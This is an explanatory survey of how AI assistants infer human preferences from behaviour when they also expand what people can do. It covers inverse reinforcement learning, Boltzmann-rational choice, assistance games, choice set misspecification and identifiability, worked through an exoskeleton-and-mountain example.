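# Inferring what people want when an AI extends what they can do

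## How an AI infers preferences, and what it assumes about the person

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from her choices, corrections, statements or instructions. Designers of AI assistants depend on it because few people can write out what they want in a form a machine can act on, but their behaviour reveals much of it. Most methods treat the person's abilities as given. This is reasonable when the machine only observes her, but not when it also gives her new actions, new senses, help with thinking, or software agents that act for her, because it then learns from behaviour it helped to produce. Augmentation here means any change by the AI that expands what a person can do, perceive, work out or have done for her.

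Suppose a woman leaves work each afternoon and walks either home or, on most days, to a nearby park. A path behind the park climbs a mountain, but it is too steep for her. An AI system records where she goes and controls an exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the legs, that would let her take the path. Before offering her the frame, the system has to judge whether she wants the park itself or just the exercise, and whether she would like the mountain more. Afterwards, it has to interpret walks that she could not have taken without the frame.

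### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual starting point. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each outcome, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers normally model the situation as a Markov decision process. They specify the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person in each state, the probability that a given action leads to a given next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, leaving only the reward function for the algorithm to find.

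Economists have worked on the same problem for longer, under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a model with 360 million parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model recovered how travellers trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

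Inferring a reward function can help predict what people will do when their options change in ways that their past behaviour doesn't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data offer almost no guide to what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted under the old tax, then computed how people with those wants would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off and bring in more revenue. The exoskeleton similarly gives the woman new options. She has never been up the mountain, so a program that copied her past walks would never suggest it. A program with a good estimate of what she gets out of the park might, but only if her wants stay the same when her options change.

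It also depends on finding the right reward function, which behaviour rarely determines. Many reward functions explain the same walks equally well. For example, one that gives every place the same score explains any walk, since nothing she did could then be a mistake. Researchers call this the problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available behaviour is enough to single out one reward function.

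### Allowing for mistakes

People often choose something other than the best option, and the inference has to leave room for that. The common remedy is Boltzmann-rational choice, the assumption that people pick better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the formula so that the choice set, the options she could in fact have chosen, is in plain view. In the simplest case, for a choice c from a choice set C under reward function r,

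P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β stands for how reliably she picks what is best by her own lights. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option, a range that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts among the model's practical attractions.

If, in the example, home is worth 1 to her, the park is worth 2, and β is 1, she goes to the park with probability e² / (e¹ + e²), about 73%. The system is not given these rewards, so it infers them from her choices using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of her choice under that function, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If it starts by giving equal probability to "park 2, home 1" and the reverse, one walk to the park raises the probability of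 the first to 73%, and five in a row raise it above 99%.

Jeon and colleagues show that the same method applies to much more than walks. Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. Even a tidy row of shoes by the door is evidence of what someone wants, because someone took the effort to line them up. In such cases the researcher has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the person's preferences.

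Few researchers think the formula is literally true of people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the most common models as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the related causal entropy maximisation, and describes all three as too simple to capture how human preferences actually relate to behaviour.

### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only observes the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) has the machine act too. In this setup, now called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, the human's, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. A robot that sees her make coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for her, not to want coffee itself. She also has a reason to teach the robot. It learns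 less from watching her brew a cup as efficiently as possible than it would if she stopped to point out where the spare coffee is.

In each round, the human and the robot both see the state of the world, each chooses an action from their own set, and both receive the same reward. The robot then updates its belief about the human's reward function based on her action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and that belief.

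Treating the person as a partner helps even in toy cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two block shapes together. If the robot assumes the person is acting as if she were alone, and initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, then from some positions no move of hers will stop it building that shape. If it expects her to signal which shape she wants, she can correct it with a single block.

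Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant doesn't know the design, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. It cut the number of blocks a simulated player had to place or break from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions. When a player knocked one block off a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

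As of 2026, researchers still cannot solve assistance games exactly in general. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a workable method for language-model agents, in which the agent looks a short way ahead and asks a question only when the likely answer is useful enough to justify bothering the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, these algorithms earn about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn.

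Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, set out the principles behind the game. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it begins unsure what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. They prove that when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will stay under her supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what she wants. Augmentation complicates the last principle, because once the robot has changed what she can do, her behaviour is evidence about that change as well as about her.

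### What the models hold fixed

Between them, the standard models hold constant the woman's set of actions, what she observes, how well she plans, and her reward function, all of which an assistant can change.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human can make two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot is far more productive, but nothing it does lets the human make three. An exoskeleton, by contrast, adds to what its wearer can do. If the mountain path has a reward of 4 and is added to the woman's choice set, then under the Boltzmann formula she goes there about 84% of the time. Her visits to the park fall from 73% to 11%, although she likes the park as much as before. A careful modeller could fit this into the 2016 definition by making the exoskeleton part of the state of the world and letting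 the action "climb" achieve nothing until she wears it, but would have to think of the mountain beforehand.

An assistant can also change what a person observes. In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted something else, such as a walk. If an assistant shows her the opening hours, she goes to a different café, although what she wants hasn't changed. *More Than Irrational* (2025) includes this sort of influence in its model of the person, who tends to accept the AI's hints when she is unsure and to rely on her own judgement when she is confident. An assistant that uses the model therefore has to keep track of her beliefs as well as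 her wants.

The models usually represent planning ability as a single constant value of β. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead use a β that rises with skill, while giving novices and experts the same reward function. They trained an AI coach that shares the controls of a simulated racing drone with a learner and steps back when a mistake would teach her something. In their study of 33 people, 40 minutes of practice with the coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

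This is a problem for preference inference, because choices reveal only the product of β and reward. By the Boltzmann formula, the log odds that the woman picks the park over home are β × (reward of park − reward of home). If help with planning raises her β from 1 to 3, she goes to the park 95% of the time. A system that still assumes β is 1 will infer that the difference in reward between park and home has tripled.

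People can plan badly in ways other than making random errors. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last. After six days, a model that treats all her errors as random assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that also allows for her giving too much weight to the present never does. If an assistant got Alice to start on the first day, the simpler model would infer that she cares about the task, even though how much she cares had not changed.

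*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still learning, whereas earlier work on fallible humans assumed that their way of choosing stayed constant over time. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can do well at naming her best action with the crude method of picking whatever she did last, but no method can reliably recover how she values her other options. If her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can estimate her rewards from how often she has picked each option. However, this learner improves through her own experience, and her set of actions never grows.

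Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward function's parameters "static". Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. The woman's preferences may respond in this way, since a month of climbing could give her a taste for heights. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) cites work in which behaviour and preferences shape each other.

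### Capability states and kinds of augmentation

It helps to have one term for her actions, observations and planning taken together. A person's capability state is what she can do, observe and work out at a given time, with whatever tools she then has. If k stands for that state, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(c | r, k) ∝ exp(β_k · E_k[r(c)]), for c in C_k,

where C_k is the set of options she has in state k, E_k[r(c)] is the reward she expects from option c given what she can observe, and β_k is how reliably she picks the best. Standard inference is the special case in which k never changes. Wang and colleagues come near this idea when they treat skill as a constraint on what a learner can achieve with an unchanged reward function, though skill is only one part of a capability state.

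In *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024) trace the idea of machines that widen human abilities to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who suggested in 1956 that people could amplify intellectual power as they do physical power, and to J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay on close partnership between people and computers. They sort present-day software by four verbs from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, which are amplify, augment, empower and enhance. Three of the seven experts they interviewed found the four hard to separate, and the definition based on them leaves out autonomous agents. Sorting software by what it changes in the capability state is more useful for inferring preferences.

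Bodily and neural devices, such as an exoskeleton or an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor, add actions. Added perception changes what a person observes. For example, a hearing aid lets someone follow conversation in a noisy restaurant she used to avoid. Cognitive tools change what a person can work out. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes randomised trials with 1,222 participants in which AI assistance improved mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while people had access to it. Access matters because the tool is part of a person's capability state, so taking it away changes that state.

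Delegation increases what a person can have done for them. One respondent in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) wanted an AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Someone who delegates this way only gives instructions and approvals, so the assistant has to learn what they want from those.

### Means and ends

People want some things for their own sake (terminal preferences) and others as a means to something else (instrumental preferences). An instrumental preference can change when a better means appears. Suppose the woman takes the lift at her office every morning. "She prefers the lift to the stairs" predicts her behaviour perfectly, but if she only wanted to arrive without sore knees, it may stop being true once she wears the exoskeleton to work. Much everyday inference produces findings of this kind. A route planner could easily infer from a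 cyclist's trips that she dislikes hills, but that dislike may mostly reflect how strong her legs are.

The mathematics of sequential choice keeps means and ends apart, at least on paper. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

the immediate reward plus, discounted by γ, the value V of the best that she can do from the state s′ where the action leaves her. The reward r stands in for her terminal preferences. Q mixes in the instrumental ones, because V depends on which actions she will have next and where they lead. An exoskeleton changes V, and with it Q, and can leave r alone. But her choices follow Q. To get from Q back to r, the observer needs an accurate model of what she could do at the time. And if a researcher lets "rides the lift" into the reward function as a feature, an instrumental preference will sit there looking like a terminal one.

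Accurate prediction does not prevent this mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time, while a model that has her goal right but gets small details of her plan wrong may predict less accurately. If she were given a tool that finishes the task in an hour, the first model would imply that she shouldn't use it, and the second that she should use it at once.

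An assistant that augments people therefore faces two questions. The first is how to interpret a person's past behaviour when the assistant has since changed what she can do, or is about to. The second is which of her wants to serve if the augmentation changes them, as when the woman who comes down from the mountain no longer cares for the park.

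## Choices read against the wrong set of options

The woman's walk to the park is evidence of what she wants only when compared with what else she could have done that afternoon. If the alternative was going home, the walk suggests that she likes being outdoors. If she could also have climbed the mountain and didn't, the same walk suggests a weaker liking for the outdoors. An assistant with a perfect record of where she went will still misjudge what she wants if it is wrong about which options she had.

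People infer what others want from their choices in much the same way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser preferred a particular item. A model that inverts a theory of decision-making gave predictions in line with their rankings.

Jeon and colleagues call their general account of such inference reward-rational choice. To the Boltzmann formula and its choice set C it adds a grounding function ψ, which links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because people often choose something other than a behaviour. The instruction "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, but the routes that obey it do. The formula becomes

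P(c | r, C) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)), with R(c) = E[r(ξ)] for ξ drawn from ψ(c),

where ξ is a course of behaviour. When someone compares two robot movements, C contains exactly those two. When she demonstrates a task, C contains every demonstration she could have given, and a wrong guess about those changes the sum in the denominator, and with it the meaning of everything she does.

### One walk, two readings

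Suppose the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to be a lover of the outdoors or a homebody, with these rewards:

| | Home | Park | Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the outdoors | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Homebody | 2 | 1 | 0 |

She has no exoskeleton yet, β is 1, and she walks to the park. Her true choice set is {home, park}, so

P(park | outdoors) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73

P(park | homebody) = e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27

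P(outdoors | park) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 73%.

The equal priors cancel. Now suppose the assistant wrongly counts the mountain as one of her options. Each denominator gains a term:

P(park | outdoors) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e³) = 2.72 / 23.80 = 0.114

P(park | homebody) = e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245

P(outdoors | park) = 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.245) = 32%.

The assistant reasons that someone who loved the outdoors would have gone up the mountain, so it mistakes her inability to climb for a lack of interest. More data makes this worse: after five walks to the park, the correct set of options gives a 99% probability that she loves the outdoors, and the wrong set gives 2%. The assistant is now nearly certain that she is a homebody, although a homebody with those three options would go to the park on only 24% of afternoons. It could find the problem by comparing its predictions with her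 record, but Bayes' rule alone only ranks the two hypotheses, that she loves the outdoors or that she is a homebody.

Small errors in a model of a person need not do this much harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that a model can be as close as you like to the person's real behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof assumes that the person deviates from the model on exactly the actions that the robot happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice. The paper then proves that the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, provided that choice probabilities respond smoothly to reward. (Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never push someone who already prefers it towards vanilla.) Simulations and data from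 real people fitted the second result.

A mistaken choice set is rarely a small error, though. With the mountain included, the model predicts that a lover of the outdoors will go there on 84% of afternoons, but the woman has never been. Leaving out an option she uses is worse, because Hong and colleagues' measure of model error becomes infinite when a person does something the model gives zero probability, which makes their guarantee vacuous.

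### Five kinds of mistake

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) works out which of a robot's mistakes about a person's options do the most harm. It labels each mistake with a letter and a number, based on how the set of options the robot assumes she had differs from her actual set. The letter is A if her set contains the best option across both sets, and B if only the robot's set contains it. The number is 1 if the robot's set contains only some of her options, 2 if it contains all of them plus others, and 3 if the two sets overlap but each contains something the other lacks. B1 cannot occur, because in type 1 mistakes the robot's set contains nothing that hers lacks. The paper leaves out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot can then detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

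| Class | Robot's set compared with the person's | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | In both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | In both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping | In both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | Only in the robot's | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | Only in the robot's | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 moves to reach a goal in the bottom right, which gives a reward of 2. The robot is given this reward but has to infer how the person feels about lava and about time spent on the way. A simulated person demonstrates the best route in her choice set. The robot then infers her reward function twice, once with her real choice set and once with a mistaken one, and plans a route from each result. Regret is the reward, under her true reward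 function, that the robot loses by using the mistaken set. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of sets per grid, for a total of 24 cases.

The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's mistake usually made no difference to how well it did. The average in B3 was high because of rare cases with very large regret, up to 24.7.

These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst item in the robot's set. In one example, she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the route she rejected, and it wrongly assumes she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. Her route is the longest in the robot's set and has the most lava, so the robot concludes that she likes lava and long routes, when she actually dislikes both. In B2 this cannot happen as long as she had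 at least two options, because the robot's set also contains the options she rejected. In A3 it cannot happen because she took the best option of all, so the robot's set cannot contain a better one.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that mistakes can cancel out. This happens if, for any two sets, the robot is as likely to assume the first while the person chooses from the second as the reverse, and she would make the same choice from either. Swapping the sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other. In A2 the mistaken set was slightly better on average than the true one, though it tended to leave the robot less confident.

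Augmentation violates both conditions. Tools mostly add options, so an assistant that looks back at old behaviour will tend to assume people had more options than they did. People also change their choices when they get a tool they like, which is usually why they wanted it.

### Before and after the exoskeleton

An assistant may interpret the woman's old walks as if she had owned the exoskeleton when she took them. If she would have loved the mountain, her best option was unavailable to her, and the mistake belongs to class B2, as in the 32% calculation. If she wouldn't have cared for it, the mistake belongs to A2 and probably does no harm. The people the assistant misreads are therefore the ones who would gain most from the tool, and the assistant may never offer it to them.

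Tools can also take options away. Suppose the woman would have to hire the frame at the park gate, so she could spend an afternoon with it in the park or on the mountain, but not at home. An assistant that interprets her old walks as choices from {park, mountain} makes a B3 mistake. If she loves the outdoors, the park is the worse option in that set, and the probability of choosing it is e¹ / (e¹ + e³) = 0.12. If she is a homebody, it is the better option, with a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. After one walk to the park, the assistant would put the chance that she loves the outdoors at 14%.

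The opposite mistake is to interpret her choices as if she had no frame when she does have one, perhaps because a friend lent it to her and the assistant doesn't know. If she climbs the mountain, the assistant can correct itself, because it had thought that was impossible. If she goes to the park, the assistant has no sign that it is wrong. It estimates a 73% chance that she loves the outdoors, but the figure should be 32%, because she could have climbed the mountain and didn't.

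When people use AI writing tools, an assistant may not get any warning that their options have changed. Someone who sends an old friend a three-page letter could have written it without AI, so the letter doesn't show that an AI drafted it in a minute. An assistant that thinks she spent the evening on it will overestimate how much the friendship means to her.

### Options that people overlook

Even an accurate list of what someone can do can be the wrong set of options for interpreting her choice, because she may not have noticed everything on it. Freedman and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet beside it, which contains more peanuts, will infer that she likes flashy wrapping and paying more. They also simulated a person who considers only routes that end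 at the goal. The robot didn't know this, and the mistake led to a regret of 0.666.

People often overlook options, even in decisions they make every day. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014, which closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of that time. They used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters, some of whom had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Within that group, people who changed their journey during the strike were about 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to be travelling a different way a week after it ended. Other ways of identifying who was affected gave differences of between 1 and 3 points. The new routes had been available all along. The Underground map distorts distances, and the effect was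 stronger where it distorts them more. An assistant that assumed these commuters knew every route would have concluded that they preferred the old one.

Users of AI tools overlook options too. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among people who pay for the business version of ChatGPT and use it every month, 19% have never tried data analysis, 14% have never used reasoning and 12% have never used search. The differences between firms are large and growing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) put output per active user in the heaviest-using tenth of firms at 8.3 times that in typical firms. A feature available to everyone is not necessarily in everyone's choice set, so a designer can't infer much from a particular user not using it.

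Assumptions about which options people considered can change how averse to risk they appear. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) studied households' choices of car insurance deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays). They found that more than three in four households made choices that only make sense if they considered just some of the deductibles on offer. Earlier studies had usually assumed that people weighed every option, which often made them look implausibly afraid of risk. Once Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for limited choice sets, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk.

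*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) estimates how many people judge risks by expected utility, the standard economic theory. The estimate is almost half if it's assumed that people may have overlooked some options, and 20% if it's assumed that they considered all of them. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), this choice of assumption even changes which brand appears to be people's favorite. If everyone in one market considered every brand, one brand's estimated share would be 17% under one assumption and 50% under the other.

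### Tagging each choice with a capability state

The most direct remedy is to store, with every choice, the capability state in which the person made it. The assistant then judges each choice against the options she had at the time:

P(r | all choices) ∝ P(r) · Π P(cᵢ | r, kᵢ),

where kᵢ is her capability state when she made choice cᵢ. Say the woman walks to the park once before she has the exoskeleton and once after. With the right tags, the probability that she loves the outdoors is 56%, since the walks point in opposite directions. If the assistant treats both as walks without the frame, it gets 88%. If it treats both as walks with the frame, it gets 18%. All three figures take for granted that the frame has not changed what she wants.

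An assistant may lack the information it needs for the tags. If it supplied the exoskeleton, it knows when she had it, but it may not know that the battery was flat on Tuesday or that she never found out about the path. It could try to infer her abilities from her behaviour, but then it would need to know or assume something about what she wants. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that methods for inferring what constrains someone simplify the problem by assuming the reward is already known. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes working out a robot's physical limits by watching it carry an object with a partner, which works only because the designers assume a model of how the robots choose their actions. If the assistant knows neither her abilities nor her wants, "she can't" and "she doesn't want to" can explain the same walk equally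 well.

One solution is to measure ability on tasks where the goal is known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a study in which seven people guided a figure around a grid using slippery controls, each working towards five different reward functions. The researchers estimated β from four of these and used it to infer the fifth, which worked better than assuming that β was 1. When the same people only had to say which of two routes was better, they made few mistakes, and estimating β mattered less. A person's β can therefore differ between interfaces, so a tag should record which one they were using. An assistant could ask the woman to walk to a particular bench in her new frame before trying to learn where she likes to go. But seven people is a very small sample, and a test like this won't reveal which options she has overlooked.

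Correct tags can still mislead if the people who get a tool are those who already wanted what it offers. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat a quarter of the time, and the rest are dog people, who do so three-quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish, but dog people usually see a list that includes fish, and cat people usually see one that doesn't. Among those offered only cats and dogs, 50% choose a dog, and among those also offered fish, 70% do. The fish affected no one's choice, but they seem to make dogs more attractive because a larger share of the people offered fish are dog people.

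If an assistant mainly offers exoskeletons to people who seem to love the outdoors, wearers will differ from non-wearers in ways that have nothing to do with the exoskeleton, and what the assistant learns from one group won't hold for the other. Tomlinson and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to choices people made from sets of options that people like them were unlikely to see. When they did this with hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, they found that high prices put customers off far less than the raw data suggested. The raw data exaggerated the effect of price because customers had been picking the cheapest of several hotels that already suited them.

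An assistant is well placed to make this correction because it can record why it offers a tool. But the method requires every kind of person to have some chance of seeing every set of options, so the assistant would sometimes have to withhold the frame from someone eager to walk and offer it to someone reluctant. The assistant also has no record of the woman's reasons if she buys the frame herself.

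### Assuming more options, or fewer

A designer who can't establish the choice set could still decide whether to risk assuming too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because this makes A2 mistakes more likely and B3 mistakes less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant* (2020). They prove that if a person always picks her best option, a robot that overestimates her abilities can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. In the example, an assistant that thinks the park was the woman's only option stays at 50%, which is closer to the correct 73% than the 32% it reaches if it wrongly counts the mountain as an option.

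They also tested the idea with ten students, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm through three tasks that the controls made difficult, such as carrying a cup of coffee that tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. One robot assumed the students could demonstrate any movement, so it learned to spill coffee as they had. Another compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as the same path with random wobbles or with fewer joystick commands. Since those would have spilled more, it inferred that the student wanted the cup upright. This second robot came closer to the intended reward, and the students rated it significantly higher. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) extends the approach to people who push the robot or state a preference.

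This is better evidence than a simulation, although the study was small and the limits came from the controls rather than from the students' bodies. The proof is also less reassuring because real people don't always pick their best option. When the woman has the frame and goes to the park anyway, an assistant that leaves out the mountain arrives at 73% instead of 32%, so underestimating what she can do leads it to a wrong conclusion. The two papers also disagree about which mistake makes robots overconfident. Freedman and colleagues' robots tended to be overconfident when they assumed too few options, and Jonnavittula and Losey's when they assumed too many. Neither assumption is safe in general, and assuming few options becomes less accurate each time a person gets a new tool.

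Economists sometimes build the choice set from a person's past choices. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, shows that the estimates then need a correction that depends on how the researcher built the set. Such a set would also leave out the mountain until the woman first climbed it.

Barseghyan and colleagues more cautiously assume only that everyone considered some minimum number of options. If the woman considered at least two of home, park and mountain, and made no mistakes, then she chose either her favourite or her second favourite. This avoids false conclusions, but we still can't tell from her walk whether she is a lover of the outdoors or a homebody, because the park is second best for both.

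### Asking the person

Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot check with the person whether it has the right choice set. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reviews economic studies, some of which use surveys to find out which options people had considered. Asking is faster than inferring the options from behaviour, because people rarely demonstrate the things they like least. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and β is 5, a robot that watches 50 demonstrations has at most a 29% chance of seeing the mug flipped.

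An assistant can also set the options itself by asking a question. If it asks "park or mountain?", it knows the woman is choosing between those two, but not what she is thinking about when she answers. She might compare the views and forget about the walk back. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) accounts for this by giving each feature of the options its own β for each question, which is zero if the person ignores that feature. But the assistant has to guess in advance which features she will attend to.

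The woman may also not know what she would like. She has never been up a mountain, so her opinion of the view is a guess. *Preference Discovery* describes how one of its authors avoided celeriac for most of her life because she thought she wouldn't like it, then tried it and did. If the woman never knew there was a path, she didn't turn it down. Once the assistant mentions the path, it becomes one of her options, so her walks from that day on need a different tag from the earlier ones.

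## What new abilities reveal about old preferences

The exoskeleton has so far led to mistakes, but it can also provide evidence that the woman's earlier walks could not. Suppose the assistant has seen her walk to the park once without the exoskeleton and puts the chance that she loves the outdoors at 73%. She then gets the exoskeleton, the assistant correctly notes this, and she climbs the mountain. As before, home, park and mountain are worth 0, 1 and 3 to a lover of the outdoors, and 2, 1 and 0 to a homebody.

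P(mountain | outdoors) = e³ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e³) = 20.09 / 23.80 = 0.844

P(mountain | homebody) = e⁰ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 1 / 11.11 = 0.090

P(outdoors | park, then mountain) = (0.73 × 0.844) / (0.73 × 0.844 + 0.27 × 0.090) = 96%.

Two more walks to the park would have done almost as well, taking the figure to 95%, but only because the assistant is considering just two kinds of person. A third kind might like the park but dislike heights, with rewards of 0 for home, 1 for the park and −1 for the mountain. Without the frame, this person and the lover of the outdoors behave identically, each going to the park on 73% of afternoons. If the assistant starts with equal probabilities for all three, a thousand walks will rule out the homebody but leave the other two tied at 50%, because choices between home and park give no evidence about the mountain. With the frame on, a single climb would then raise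 the probability that she loves the outdoors from 50% to 90%, while a single walk to the park would instead lower it to 15%.

### What one environment leaves open

Researchers who study this problem usually talk about environments, meaning the available actions and where they lead. A new ability changes the environment in this sense even if the landscape stays the same, because "climb" now takes the woman to the top.

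Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. They assume a person who follows the Boltzmann formula while looking ahead to later rewards, and an observer who knows precisely how often she takes each action in each state. The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each state s, and the reward function

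r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

will produce exactly the behaviour observed. Here π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that it leads to s′, and γ is the discount factor. With three places and three actions there are nine rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies only six independent facts, since the frequencies in each place have to add up to one, so three numbers remain free.

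The free numbers are the values of being in each place, including everything she can do from there. She may go to the park because she likes it or because it's on the way to a bakery, and in a fixed environment the two reasons can look the same. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may fail to identify the reward function needed in another. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some kinds of data let the learnt reward take any value for actions whose effects differ in the new environment.

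### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can change the environment can learn much more about what someone wants. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter with complete control over where actions lead can determine a person's rewards up to a constant added to every reward and a scaling of them all. This remaining ambiguity doesn't matter, because for someone who always acts optimally, such changes affect only the units.

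The experimenter first finds the best and worst places by offering choices between pairs, halving the list of candidates for each in every round. For every other place, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which gives the value of that place. One environment can contain such a choice for every place, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of places and ε is the acceptable error.

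Nobody has that much control over a real person's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated walker, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. From any single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random.

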